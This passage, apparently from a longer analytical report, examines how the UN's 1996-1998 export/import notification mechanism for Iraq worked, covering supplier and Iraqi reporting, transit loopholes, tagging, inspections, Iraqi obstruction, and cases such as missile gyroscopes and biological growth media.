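Vaccines were an exception because an epidemic might not allow time for the usual steps. In an emergency, Iraq could import them and notify UNSCOM at the same time. It had to name the supplier, and UNSCOM sent its consent to that company rather than through Iraq.

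UNSCOM could also learn from sales that never took place. If the European government had refused to allow the reactor's export, UNSCOM would have learned from the refusal what Iraq was looking for and perhaps found signs of a hidden programme. Inspectors might also have anticipated that Iraq would try another country next, as it had in the 1980s. The drafters therefore counted information on denied exports among the mechanism's main benefits.

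Governments also had to report attempts to evade the system, but the mechanism and the resolution differ on how much they had to report. For prohibited goods, the mechanism required governments to pass on what suppliers told them and only encouraged them to share anything else they knew. The resolution required states to report any information "at their disposal" about attempts to circumvent the mechanism or to supply prohibited items. But it also referred back to the mechanism's weaker paragraph, which gave a government that was reluctant to report, or was protecting its intelligence sources, some room to argue that it could withhold what it knew.

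### Goods that changed destination on the way

Goods were hardest to report when their export papers named a destination other than Iraq. Iraq's brokers had relied on such false destinations in the 1980s. If a broker had said the reactor was for a dairy in a neighbouring country, the manufacturer might have believed it, and its government would have had no reason to notify anyone.

The drafters saw this danger, noting that customs services usually treat such shipments as transit goods, which do not count as imports into the countries they pass through and so may escape the usual import controls. Paragraph 27 of the mechanism was supposed to close the gap by requiring a transit country to notify the Joint Unit if it received information that Iraq had become the final destination after the goods left their country of origin.

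The duty was weak because it began only when the transit country received this information, and traders who knew the real destination had every reason to hide it. Paragraph 27 did not require customs officers to look for listed goods in transit, question the papers or confirm that a shipment had reached the buyer named on them.

The mechanism's definition of a supplier had the same limitation. It covered any participant in the transaction who became aware that the goods were going to Iraq, which could include a broker or freight handler as well as the manufacturer. A company that did not know, or could plausibly deny knowing, fell outside the definition.

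Goods can stay under customs control in a bonded warehouse before anyone pays duty on them. If a government learned that the owner of listed goods in such a warehouse had redirected them to Iraq, it had to inform the Joint Unit. This rule also depended on what the government knew, but it was somewhat more promising than the one on transit, because customs officers supervise these warehouses and may see the new shipping instructions. It would still have failed if the owner had given a false destination.

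A stricter rule could have required transit countries to check every listed item and obtain proof of delivery, but this would have been expensive for busy ports, which would have had to search through large amounts of trade unrelated to Iraq. The drafters relied instead on UNSCOM's right to inspect any entry point in Iraq without notice and to make Iraq hold a shipment unopened until inspectors arrived. Inspectors could catch the reactor at the border this way if they knew where to look.

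### Turning the duty into national law

The Council's decision bound governments, so each had to find a way to make its companies report. Resolution 1051 called on states to adopt the necessary national measures as soon as possible. Under the method suggested in the mechanism, a government would require companies to apply for a national export licence, and the licensing office would use the application to fill in the UN form. Governments could choose another method or adopt stricter controls.

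Existing licensing rules did not always cover the sales that governments had to report, because, as Pearson observed, the UN list was much broader than the control lists of the United Kingdom, the European Union and the Australia Group. A 70-litre glass-lined reactor, for example, was above the UN threshold but below the European one. This hardly mattered while sanctions lasted, because a company needed approval to sell Iraq almost anything. Once sanctions ended, a European company might have been able to sell Iraq that reactor without asking its government, which would then have had nothing to report. To prevent this, governments needed a separate legal duty covering sales to Iraq of anything on the UN list.

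It is unclear how many of them created one. Pearson thought it reasonable to assume that a number of states had begun to set up the necessary arrangements, but he gave no count. Staatscourant's *Buitenwerkingstelling In- en uitvoerbesluit Irak 1991* (1996), a notice in the Dutch government gazette, shows some of the legal work involved. On 30 December 1996, three months after the supplier governments' duty began, Dutch ministers suspended their country's 1991 import and export decree on Iraq. The notice gives changes in UN and European Union sanctions as the reason for revising the Dutch rules. The ministers placed these rules entirely under the Sanctions Act of 1977 because they no longer considered the ordinary trade law an adequate basis. They acted quickly to avoid having two sets of rules in force at once.

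The Dutch notice concerns sanctions on Iraq in general and does not mention resolution 1051 or notifications. It is good evidence that a trading nation had to revise its laws as UN measures changed, but it does little to show that Dutch exporters were reporting dual-use sales.

The monitoring plans required Iraq to pass national measures to implement them. In October 1996, the United Nations recorded that Iraq had often promised these measures but still had not introduced them. UNSCOM described them as the one important element missing from the monitoring system. Iraq's government had to report imports even without them, but a private Iraqi trader who imported equipment may have had no clear legal duty to tell the authorities. If a form was missing, the government could then blame the trader.

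### How the Joint Unit protected commercial secrets

A notification could reveal who was selling what to Iraq, and when. A rival manufacturer could have used this to make the fertiliser plant a better offer. The Council therefore allowed only UNSCOM and the IAEA to see the contents of the forms. Other governments had no right to see them, and neither did the 661 Committee, although it already received much of the same information through requests for approval.

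The restriction applied only as far as it was consistent with the two organisations' duties. This seems to have allowed them to tell the Council about a violation, or to warn all states about excessive purchases of a product, even if they learned of the problem from a confidential form.

Secrecy also made the reports more useful for catching false statements. UNMOVIC reported that in declarations about its past programmes, Iraq often named suppliers that inspectors had not known about, because it was unsure how much foreign governments had already told the inspectors. The same uncertainty could encourage Iraq to report new purchases truthfully. Iraq was less uncertain about an ordinary sale, because it had given the supplier the transaction number and could expect a matching form.

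The rules promised confidentiality, but according to UNMOVIC, governments handed over their most sensitive information about Iraq's procurement only after they were satisfied that the inspectors were keeping it secure. A shortage of office space made this harder for the Joint Unit. UNSCOM's staff in New York had tripled since 1991, but the UN Secretariat had given it no more space. In October 1996, the United Nations recorded that the shortage had severely limited the number of experts who could join the unit, and that UNSCOM was still waiting for the additional secure rooms it needed to handle commercially sensitive forms.

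## Comparing the reports and inspecting the goods

In the fertiliser plant example, Iraq and the manufacturer's government each sent the Joint Unit a form about the same 2,000-litre reactor. The unit had to check whether the two forms agreed, and inspectors had to check whether the reactor had reached the plant. The forms could lead inspectors to a shipment they would otherwise have missed, but only an inspection could expose a false description or find goods that nobody had reported. In a 1995 account of the monitoring system, the United Nations listed notifications alongside inspections, aerial surveillance, sensors, tags and seals, and warned that none would be enough alone.

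### What the Joint Unit did with the forms

The Joint Unit was in New York because more governments had diplomats there than anywhere else, and the drafters wanted exporters' governments to have a single address for their forms. Its staff passed each form to UNSCOM or the IAEA, depending on the goods. UNSCOM reported in October 1996 that its nuclear experts also helped the IAEA analyse the nuclear forms.

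The drafters wanted both organisations to have their own technical experts, because it often takes an engineer to judge what a pump or valve could do. If the unit had relied on one government's specialists, Iraq or a competing exporter could have accused it of bias.

The unit kept the forms on paper and in a computer database that a UN member state had developed for it. Staff compared them with Iraq's declarations and with what inspectors had found. Paragraph 18 of the mechanism, which is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995), gives five uses for this information:

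- identifying possible prohibited work from exports that governments had refused
- tagging equipment as it entered Iraq
- checking that imported goods were where Iraq said they were
- learning of new sites that needed monitoring
- noticing when Iraq imported more of something than its civilian economy could use

Inspectors could learn from a single form that a reactor was on its way and needed a tag. To notice excessive imports, staff had to add up the quantities on many forms and draw up a material balance, which compares what a country has made or imported with what it can account for. Suppose the forms for one year showed imports of 3,000 tonnes of chlorine, and Iraq made none itself. If inspectors found that water-treatment plants had used 2,200 tonnes and factories 500, Iraq would have had to show them the other 300 tonnes or explain where they had gone.

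The forms supplied only the import figure in such a calculation. Inspectors had to get the other figures from records at Iraqi sites, so the result was only as accurate as those records. The method also worked poorly for materials that Iraq had in very large amounts. Iraq held over 2 million tonnes of sulphur in October 1998, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998). Nobody could have measured a stock of that size accurately enough to notice a few hundred missing tonnes.

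If the figures suggested excessive buying, UNSCOM or the IAEA could call on Iraq to stop, and the Joint Unit could then warn all states. Paragraph 29 of the mechanism provided for the same steps when the goods were better than Iraq's civilian work required. For example, if a plant that handled only water ordered expensive corrosion-resistant valves, even a small order could have prompted these steps.

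All this work needed secure rooms, which the unit lacked in 1996. By April 1997, the United Nations had reported that the arrangements for keeping the forms confidential were in place and that UNSCOM was getting more space on the 30th floor of the headquarters building. But in October 1998, UNSCOM still described its New York offices as extremely inadequate.

### How many transactions the unit heard about

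UNSCOM gave the number of reported transactions in its half-yearly reports to the Council. In October 1997, the United Nations put the total at about 75. Pearson had counted some 30 by April of that year, so about 45 were reported over the next six months. The United Nations' April *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) records about 50 more between October 1997 and April 1998. The unit received reports of about 60 between April and October 1998.

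These figures add up to roughly 185 transactions by October 1998, with the half-yearly number doubling in two years. UNSCOM attributed the growth to the oil-for-food programme, which accounted for most of the reported goods by early 1998. The total includes planned sales, so fewer shipments may have reached Iraq.

Sanctions kept the number of transactions to about two a week, which is very little for a country's trade in industrial chemicals, laboratory equipment and machine tools. Even so, UNSCOM told the Council in April 1998 that it would need significantly more resources to carry out the existing procedures in full. The figures show that the system could handle a small volume of trade under sanctions, but they give little reason to think the same staff could have coped once Iraq was free to buy.

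UNSCOM did not break its half-yearly figures down by who had reported each sale, so its reports do not show whether Iraq and the suppliers' governments agreed on nearly every transaction or on only half of them. The rate of agreement would have been the most direct measure of how well the paperwork was working.

### What a missing form could mean

The Joint Unit could find itself in four situations when a listed item went to Iraq.

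| Who reported the shipment | Possible explanations | How the inspectors could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and the supplier's government | An ordinary sale, or a false description that buyer and seller had agreed on | Visit the end user and compare the goods with the forms |
| Iraq only | The supplier's government misunderstood the rules or did not have to report the item, or the supplier did not know the goods were going to Iraq | Inspect the goods and ask the supplier's government about the sale |
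| The supplier's government only | Iraq was late, overlooked the item or was hiding the purchase | Ask Iraq for its form and visit the end user |
| Neither | Both sides overlooked the sale, or buyer and seller were hiding it | Look for the goods without help from the forms |

When only Iraq filed a form for a shipment, the reason was often innocent, because Iraq had to report more types of goods than the exporting governments did. Some governments also failed to report goods that were on their list. In April 1998, UNSCOM found governments' cooperation generally satisfactory but noted that they still did not fully understand which items needed a form.

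The chemical list added to the confusion because it covered mixtures as well as pure chemicals. Read literally, it could have required a form for a shipment of paint or soap that contained a listed ingredient. One government might have reported such a shipment while another ignored an identical one. In January 1999, UNSCOM proposed telling Iraq and other states that it did not want forms for listed chemicals in products such as cosmetics, medicines, soaps and paints.

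A case deserved more attention when only the supplier's government had filed a form. Iraq was supposed to report first, and it knew that the supplier might report too. But the unit had to allow for late forms and cancelled orders before it treated a missing Iraqi form as evidence of concealment. The supplier's form gave inspectors a product, a seller and usually a destination, so they could settle many of these cases by checking in person.

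### How two lists can reveal a third

Two independent lists can also be used to estimate how many shipments are missing from both. Biologists estimate wild animal populations in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many in a second catch are marked.

As an invented example, suppose honest companies send 100 shipments of listed goods to Iraq in a year. Iraq reports 90 of them, the suppliers' governments report 80, and each side's mistakes are independent of the other's. Iraq will then report about 90 per cent of the 80 shipments that the governments report, or 72. Iraq alone will report 18, the governments alone will report 8, and both sides will miss the remaining 2.

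The Joint Unit would see only 98 shipments. But it could work out from the matches that Iraq reports about 90 per cent of what suppliers report (72 out of 80). If Iraq is equally reliable for all other shipments, its 90 reports must represent 90 per cent of the total. The calculation is:

Estimated total = Iraq's reports × suppliers' reports ÷ matches = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

The estimate is correct, and it includes the 2 shipments that neither side reported. The table shows what happens when the circumstances change.

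| Case | Actual shipments | Iraq reports | Suppliers report | Matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides make honest, unrelated mistakes | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 |
| Iraq also hides 10 purchases from honest suppliers | 110 | 90 | 88 | 72 | 110 |
| Buyer and seller together hide 10 purchases | 110 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 |
| The same 20 shipments confuse both sides | 100 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 95 |

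When Iraq doesn't declare 10 purchases it made from suppliers who know nothing of the scheme, the suppliers' governments still report about 8 of them, and the estimate rises to the correct figure of 110. The unit also receives the forms for those 8 purchases, which are more useful to inspectors than the estimate because they describe particular goods Iraq left out.

If the seller helps the buyer hide the 10 shipments, they appear on neither list. The numbers in the calculation don't change, so the estimate stays at 100 although 110 shipments have entered the country. It would still be 100 if the buyer and seller had hidden a thousand. Comparing forms can therefore catch carelessness and cheating by one side, but not collusion, however carefully staff compare them.

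Collusion was a realistic danger, because Iraq had used brokers in the 1980s. A broker who helps to hide a purchase will not ask his government to report it. The method can fail even when the manufacturer is honest, because the broker can also deceive the manufacturer about the destination.

The last case in the table involves no dishonesty. Both sides report the 80 straightforward shipments, but the other 20 contain goods that are hard to classify, and each side reports only half of these. Both miss the same 5 shipments, and the estimate of 95 leaves out nearly all of them. This could easily have happened with paints, mixtures and equipment close to a threshold.

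The transaction number had a similar effect, because a supplier who received one from Iraq knew that the sale had to be reported. If Iraq didn't send a number, the supplier might never have learned that a form was necessary. Greater dependence between the two lists would have made them look more complete, but it would also have made agreement between them weaker evidence that every sale had been reported.

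### The inspectors who followed the imports

Before the Council approved the mechanism, some governments asked how inspectors would check imports inside Iraq. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, answered them in a July 1995 letter that Eitel later forwarded to the Council. The import specialists in Baghdad would visit the sites Iraq had named as end users and any other place where they had reason to expect unreported goods. Ekéus left open stationing inspectors at border crossings and customs posts, depending on how well Iraq cooperated.

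The resident export/import group in Baghdad changed often, and the fourth group was in place by January 1997. In October 1998, the group had five inspectors from five countries.

Visiting teams supplemented this group. After the inspections of 1995 and May 1996, a third team visited several sites between 14 and 25 November 1996 to learn more about import procedures. In 1998, UNSCOM inspected Iraq's customs service and import system again to see which parts of the mechanism needed adjusting. To tell whether the papers for a pump were complete, inspectors had to know which ministry ordered it, who cleared it through customs and where it was stored.

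The resident group carried out about 130 inspections between April and October 1997, some of them at points of entry. Over the same six months, the Joint Unit learned of about 45 new transactions. Inspectors therefore had time to visit a site more than once, or to check several places for one shipment. They made about 70 more inspections in the last months of 1998, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999).

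UNSCOM's chemical, biological and missile teams and the IAEA's nuclear team, rather than the import group, followed the goods for the rest of their working lives. In *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*, Türk and van Walsum (1999), the ambassadors of Slovenia and the Netherlands, circulated UNSCOM's own description of how the teams worked together. Once chemical goods arrived, the chemical team had to certify that the declared customer had received them and was using them as the notification stated. The biological team tracked equipment and supplies to the end user and recorded their purpose. UNSCOM judged that the arrangement for chemicals worked satisfactorily.

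If the fertiliser plant's reactor had arrived in 1997, the import group could have compared its papers with the two forms, and the chemical team could then have visited the plant to check the reactor's size and lining. Later visits would have shown whether the plant was using it to make fertiliser. Inspectors also monitored places that only stored or passed on goods. The chemical team's list included about ten government and private companies that bought and distributed reportable items, and the biological team covered storage depots and import agencies.

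These checks had practical limits. Inspectors needed two to three hours to drive from Baghdad to chemical sites in central Iraq and five to six hours to reach those in the north and south. UNSCOM admitted that this gave Iraq several hours' warning of a visit to the more distant sites. The chemical team took about two months to visit every site on its list. Its members usually served for three months and needed about two months to learn how Iraq's chemical industry worked, so many of them left soon after becoming fully effective.

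### Tagging equipment and checking Iraq's declarations

A tag linked a particular machine to its file. UNSCOM tagged biological equipment with bar-coded labels that showed tampering if someone tried to remove them. When inspectors attached a label, they recorded where the equipment was, where it had come from and what Iraq had used it for. On the next visit, they could tell whether a fermenter was the one in the file or a similar model put in its place.

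Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving tagged chemical equipment. UNSCOM's experts in New York considered each proposed move, and inspectors in Iraq checked the result. UNSCOM accepted most but rejected several because they would have brought together equipment that Iraq could have used for prohibited work with little or no modification. In several other cases, Iraq moved equipment without permission, and UNSCOM intervened when it found out.

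These rules gave UNSCOM considerably more power after a sale than before it. Iraq could import a dual-use reactor without UNSCOM's consent, but once inspectors had tagged the reactor, Iraq needed consent to move it to another factory.

UNSCOM reported the following figures for 1997 and 1998.

| Monitoring team | Sites under monitoring, October 1998 | Tagged equipment, October 1997 | Tagged equipment, October 1998 |
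|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 63 | 143 | 159 |
| Chemical | 120 | 323 | 518 |
| Biological | 91 | 893 | 1,335 |

The total rose from 1,359 to 2,012 in a year. UNSCOM had also tagged more than 2,000 missiles that Iraq was allowed to keep, so that inspectors could check that nobody had altered them to fly farther. In January 1999, UNSCOM reported 833 tagged pieces of chemical equipment, many more than in October. The increase may reflect new tagging or a different way of counting.

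The growing number of tags does not measure imports, because inspectors kept finding older equipment that Iraq had never declared, and they tagged most of it. They also left a great deal untagged. The biological list alone covered many thousands of pieces of equipment and materials in Iraq, including crop sprayers on farms. Tags also could not track goods that factories consume, such as the chemicals that went into a reactor. To follow those, inspectors had to compare deliveries, stocks and production records.

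Inspectors could also compare the forms and the tags with Iraq's declarations, due every January and July. If a new reactor was missing from the plant's next declaration, inspectors could ask whether the reactor had ever arrived or whether the plant had passed it on.

Iraq's declarations were often unreliable. In the six months to April 1997, the chemical team found about 200 important dual-use items that Iraq had not declared, including distillation columns, glass reactors and heat exchangers, along with about 800 related pieces. Inspectors also found that factories had often given accurate information to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which changed it before passing it to UNSCOM. They could show this because the factories still had the originals.

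This finding is a reason to trust the import forms less, because the directorate also kept Iraq's import files and was the inspectors' main contact. It had the opportunity to alter both the declarations and the notifications, so a match between them was weak evidence on its own. The factory's own records were better evidence, and the supplier's form was better still because it came from outside Iraq.

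### The presumption against unreported goods

Paragraph 10 of the mechanism allowed UNSCOM and the IAEA to presume that Iraq had bought an unreported item for a prohibited purpose, and to have it destroyed. Importing an item without reporting it also violated the monitoring rules, whatever Iraq was doing with the item.

The presumption spared inspectors from having to prove Iraq's intent. A fermenter looks the same whether its owner intends to make vaccine or anthrax, so an inspector who found one in a warehouse could rarely have proved what Iraq had planned. Under paragraph 10, the inspector needed to show only that the fermenter was on the list, that it had entered Iraq after the reporting duty began, and that Iraq had not filed a form, after which Iraq had to explain itself.

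Proving the date of import could still be difficult. Iraq had bought large amounts of equipment before 1990, and a used pump without papers might have arrived in 1988 or 1997. Serial numbers, contracts and information from the manufacturer could establish the date, which is partly why the rules required Iraq to keep full import files. For older equipment, UNSCOM had to rely on its separate right to destroy undeclared dual-use items under the monitoring plan. In September 1997, it used this right to have 197 pieces of glass equipment from Iraq's former chemical weapons plant destroyed.

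In practice, UNSCOM was usually more lenient. It reported in October 1998 that it had tagged most of the undeclared equipment its chemical inspectors had found. This made sense for a pump that a water-treatment plant was plainly using, because destroying it would have harmed civilians and a tag was enough to monitor it. But it also meant that Iraq could often keep equipment it had not declared. A buyer who expects to lose only secrecy has less reason to report than paragraph 10 suggests, although buying something with no credible civilian use remained much riskier.

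### Iraq's cooperation and obstruction

The presumption was useful only if inspectors could reach the goods. In October 1996, UNSCOM reported that Iraq was cooperating well with most of the monitoring, and said the missing notifications and undeclared equipment showed at least negligence. Six months later, it was much more critical, reporting that the Iraqi officials who accompanied inspectors had interrupted interviews and told factory staff to give false answers or none. Iraq had also told sites to turn inspectors away unless someone from Iraq's monitoring directorate was present, and had tried to make inspectors ask the directorate before taking documents they found.

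These restrictions directly threatened import checks. An inspector who suspected that a reactor had gone to the wrong plant needed to arrive before anyone could move it, and needed to see the delivery papers before anyone could replace them. Waiting for an official from the directorate gave Iraq time to do both.

In April 1997, Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq was committed to monitoring and did not disagree with its aims. But that October, UNSCOM reported that Iraqis had moved equipment without notice, claimed not to have keys to locked rooms, and hidden items after inspectors arrived. It acknowledged that such incidents were few compared with the more than 700 inspections its teams had made in six months. The low proportion is not very reassuring, because a country with something to hide would need to obstruct only the few visits that threatened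 to reveal it.

Iraq described its own conduct very differently. In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), an Iraqi National Monitoring Directorate paper sent to the IAEA's member states that September, Iraq claimed to have cooperated fully and given inspectors unrestricted access to all relevant facilities. It pointed out that the IAEA had made more than 1,000 monitoring inspections since August 1994, most without notice, and had never detected prohibited equipment or activity. Iraq was also filing half-yearly declarations for nearly 160 sites.

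The document covers only the nuclear field, so it does not address UNSCOM's complaints about chemical, biological and missile sites. It was also meant to persuade the IAEA to report that Iraq had met its obligations, which would have helped to end the embargo. Still, the number of nuclear inspections is good evidence that monitoring could work in Iraq for years. UNSCOM itself considered Iraq's cooperation acceptable in most of its chemical inspections. The two sides disagreed more about what happened when inspectors did not get in than about how often they did.

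On 29 October 1997, weeks after making these claims, Iraq announced that Americans could no longer take part in UNSCOM's work. It turned away teams that included Americans, so UNSCOM had to stop its inspections until 22 November. During the dispute, Iraq moved important dual-use equipment out of view of the monitoring cameras, and someone tampered with the cameras. When UNSCOM asked where the equipment had been, Iraq replied that this information was not necessary. Inspectors later found that someone had cut the power cables to the cameras at one site, which Iraq blamed on a psychopath.

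Follow-up inspections found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for prohibited work, but the inspectors could not say where it had been during those weeks. A tag lets an inspector identify a machine on sight but doesn't record where the machine has been between inspections. The cameras were meant to cover that time at the most important sites, but Iraq had shown that it could disable them.

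The dispute that began on 5 August 1998 did more damage to the search for unreported goods. Iraq stopped cooperating on disarmament but promised that monitoring could continue. It then barred inspectors from undeclared sites, where they wanted to check for hidden dual-use equipment, and on 23 September Iraqi officials blocked a team at one of them. The import group could still confirm that reported goods had arrived at the sites named on the forms. But UNSCOM had lost much of its ability to look elsewhere, which was the only way to find a shipment that both buyer and seller had hidden.

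On 31 October, Iraq stopped the remaining monitoring. It then reversed its decision and inspectors resumed work on 17 November, but UNSCOM withdrew them again on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes began. Iraq filed no notifications after 15 December.

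## What the mechanism detected and missed from 1996 to 1998

Iraq, its suppliers' governments and the inspectors all took part in the mechanism from October 1996 to December 1998. Sanctions kept trade small during that time, and Iraq obstructed some inspections, but it is still the longest test of combining reports from both sides with visits to the goods.

UNMOVIC later found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any of its declared imports from 1996 to 1998 in a prohibited weapons programme. It also reported that inspectors had noticed several cases in those years in which Iraqi facilities obtained listed dual-use goods outside the mechanism.

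### How much the favourable finding is worth

UNMOVIC's first conclusion is fairly well supported for goods that inspectors could visit. The Joint Unit had heard of only about 185 transactions by October 1998, while the import group alone made at least 200 inspections in 1997 and 1998. An Iraqi plant that misused a declared reactor would have run a real risk of discovery. But a government planning to make weapons has little reason to use equipment it has just reported, so the conclusion is weak evidence about purchases that Iraq hid.

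The phrase "no evidence" should also be read carefully. In the same 2005 account, UNMOVIC wrote that there was no evidence Iraq had used any of the goods it sought between 1991 and 1995 in prohibited programmes, but the account's next paragraph describes an Iraqi agent buying guidance parts for prohibited missiles in those years. UNMOVIC corrected the statement in its longer account by making an exception for missile parts.

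Inspectors had earlier drawn favourable conclusions, generally based on Iraq's own declarations, and had to revise them. In *Disarmament* (1999), UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years, including about prohibited work that continued while inspectors were monitoring the country.

One example was the Volga, an anti-aircraft missile that Iraq was allowed to keep. When monitoring began in 1993, UNSCOM thought it enough to watch the main maintenance sites, partly with cameras. After August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had secretly modified the missile to hit ground targets more than 100 kilometres away, and had test-flown it. UNSCOM reported that it decided in January 1996 to tag every Volga missile.

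After 1995, UNSCOM insisted on documents and physical evidence, so its findings for 1996 to 1998 rest on better methods than its earlier ones. But the Volga case shows that inspectors can watch declared sites carefully and still miss a programme elsewhere.

UNMOVIC was also judging a system that it ran itself, so it had an interest in showing that its methods worked. In its longer account, it claimed that checks at entry points, storage sites and end users had given "a sufficient degree of confidence" that Iraq was not misusing listed goods, and it called the mechanism an example of efficient trade regulation. Its admission that Iraq bought goods outside the mechanism deserves more trust than this praise.

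### The local market

When inspectors asked about the unreported foreign goods, Iraq said that its facilities had bought them from private Iraqi trading companies, which it called the "local market". A plant that needed a foreign pump could buy one from a dealer in Baghdad instead of ordering it from abroad through a ministry.

Iraq should have reported such a pump when it entered the country, whoever imported it. In practice, the pump could arrive unreported even if nobody in the chain lied. The plant had placed no foreign order that it needed to report, and without the promised national legislation, the dealer might never have heard of the forms. If the manufacturer had sold the pump to a wholesaler in a neighbouring country, the manufacturer's government had no reason to file a form either.

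Anyone who visited the plant could still see the pump. Inspectors in Iraq could often identify a manufacturer or supplier from serial numbers, labels and the markings on shipping crates, which sometimes included a code for the end user. If they had also had the dealer's invoice, they could have traced the sale in both directions.

UNMOVIC saw the local market as a sign that private entrepreneurs and their networks were taking over Iraq's purchasing from government institutions and state trading companies. It did not identify the goods, facilities or dates in the several cases, or explain how inspectors had noticed each one. Nor did it say whether they had destroyed any of the goods, as the rules allowed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cases involved spare pumps for a waterworks or machine tools for a missile factory.

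The number of similar purchases that inspectors missed is also unknown. Comparing the two sets of forms would not help, because a local-market purchase could be absent from both. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors noticed five such purchases. The likely total would be about 10 if they had an even chance of noticing each one, but about 50 if they had a one-in-ten chance. Nobody measured this chance, so "several" is only a minimum.

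### Other discrepancies that inspectors found

UNSCOM documented a few more cases in its report on April to October 1996, when the mechanism was just starting.

| What UNSCOM found | How it found out | Was it an unreported import? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared dual-use chemicals and equipment | Visits by the resident chemical team | Unknown, because UNSCOM gave no import dates |
| An undeclared biological laboratory unit at Tuwaitha, and undeclared key equipment | Comparison of Iraq's declarations with what was at the sites | Unknown, for the same reason |
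| Inventory tags missing from two pieces of dual-use equipment | Monitoring of tagged equipment | No, the equipment was already on file |
| An industrial chiller moved without notice | Monitoring of tagged equipment, then questions to Iraq | No, but Iraq had changed its declared use |

The chiller came from Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory. When UNSCOM had the factory destroyed in May and June 1996, it spared three chillers because Iraq wanted them for hospitals. Iraq then moved one to an industrial plant without the required 30 days' notice and told UNSCOM the chiller would serve the production lines there. UNSCOM put a camera on it. In September, Iraq asked for permission to move all three to hospitals. The same could happen with an import if the owner stated the intended use truthfully on the form and changed his mind a few months later.

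By April 1997, the chemical team had also found roughly 200 undeclared items during site visits, but much of this equipment may have been older than the mechanism.

Neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC credited a notification form with exposing any of these cases. The forms were still useful because inspectors could use them to identify legitimate new goods, and an unreported pump would have attracted less attention if no other pump had a form. Iraq may also have reported some purchases only because it expected the suppliers' governments to report them. A list of discoveries does not show this deterrent effect, and neither commission tried to estimate it.

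### The missile gyroscopes

The best-documented case of illicit buying began before the mechanism did and involved gyroscopes, which sense rotation and which a missile's guidance system uses to keep the missile on course. UNSCOM had already gathered firm evidence that Iraq received gyroscope components for its prohibited Scud missiles until the autumn of 1991, months after the ceasefire. Iraq admitted this in December 1994.

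Iraq was buying again between 1993 and 1995, when a foreign buyer who worked closely with its security and intelligence service looked for missile guidance parts in three countries. He found suppliers in one of them and used private companies and middlemen to send the parts on to a third country.

In 1995, Jordanian authorities intercepted a shipment of advanced gyroscopes bound for Iraq. UNSCOM called it a partial shipment, and other deliveries had already arrived. UNSCOM also identified a supplier and the network behind the purchase.

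Iraq first denied any involvement. It later acknowledged receiving some of the items, but claimed to have destroyed them without inspectors present. In UNMOVIC's longer account, however, Iraq handed over parts from earlier deliveries after the interception. Iraq may have destroyed some parts and kept others, or it may have changed its story.

UNSCOM and the Iraqi government then investigated the case together. Iraq supplied substantial documentation and let inspectors question people who had taken part. This clarified many aspects of the case, but in October 1996 Iraq was still withholding other documents that UNSCOM had requested.

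Would the mechanism have exposed the purchase earlier? The table applies its main rules to the case.

| Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Iraq had to report its order | None, because Iraq would have had to report its own violation |
| The supplier's government had to report the export | Little, because the parts went to another country first and the government may not have known about Iraq |
| Governments had to report what they knew of attempts to supply prohibited goods | Possibly useful, if a company had become suspicious of the buyer and told its government |
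| A transit country had to report goods once it learned that they were going to Iraq | Useful for the shipment its authorities discovered, but not for the earlier ones |
| Inspectors could search entry points and sites in Iraq | Possibly useful, if someone had told them where to look |
| Inspectors could presume that unreported goods had a prohibited purpose | None, because the parts were prohibited anyway |

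The duty to report attempted purchases might have produced the earliest warning. The buyer visited three countries, and UNMOVIC mentions suppliers in only one. If companies in the other two had refused to sell to him, their governments could have warned UNSCOM before anything shipped. But he may not have told the companies that he was buying for Iraq.

Each useful rule worked only after an outsider had noticed something. But once officials had seized one shipment, inspectors could trace the suppliers, companies and bank accounts behind it, and Iraq could no longer maintain its denial.

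### The growth media and the value of sellers' records

Growth media are nutrient mixtures for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but producing bacteria in bulk takes far more. A country's purchases of growth media can therefore indicate how much bacteria it could make.

UNSCOM had suspected since its first biological inspection, in August 1991, that Iraq had pursued biological weapons. In the autumn of 1994, it reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a material balance for the equipment and complex growth media that Iraq had acquired. Inspectors also obtained sales figures from the supplier they had traced through its packaging.

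A seller's figures are useful in such a calculation because the buyer cannot change them. Suppose a company's records showed sales of 10 tonnes to Iraq, and inspectors could account for 1 tonne in hospitals. Iraq would have to produce the other 9 tonnes or explain what it had done with them. If inspectors had only Iraq's import figures, Iraq could declare that it had bought 1 tonne.

The review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons factory. UNSCOM sent more inspectors, who interviewed over 50 Iraqis, and confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995. Iraq repeated its denial in a formal declaration that March. On 1 July it admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but still denied having put biological agents into weapons.

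The sales data helped to force this admission, and UNMOVIC counted it among the cases in which procurement information was "absolutely critical". But UNSCOM also credited inspections and interviews, so the seller's records were only part of the evidence. The records also could not show what Iraq had done with the bacteria. Iraq admitted filling weapons only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its military industries, left for Jordan.

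The quantities remained useful after the admission. In October 1996, UNSCOM reported that Iraq had understated the materials it had acquired for the programme. Experts had made two estimates of how much biological agent Iraq could have produced, one from the growth media it consumed and one from the capacity of its equipment. Both were far above the amounts Iraq declared.

Sellers' records helped in other fields too. A former supplier gave inspectors the quantity and serial numbers of the operational missiles Iraq had bought, so they could count missiles individually instead of relying on Iraq's total. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) records that UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles of prohibited range. In the chemical field, suppliers' data helped inspectors identify dozens of undeclared pieces of equipment that Iraq had bought for its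 weapons programme.

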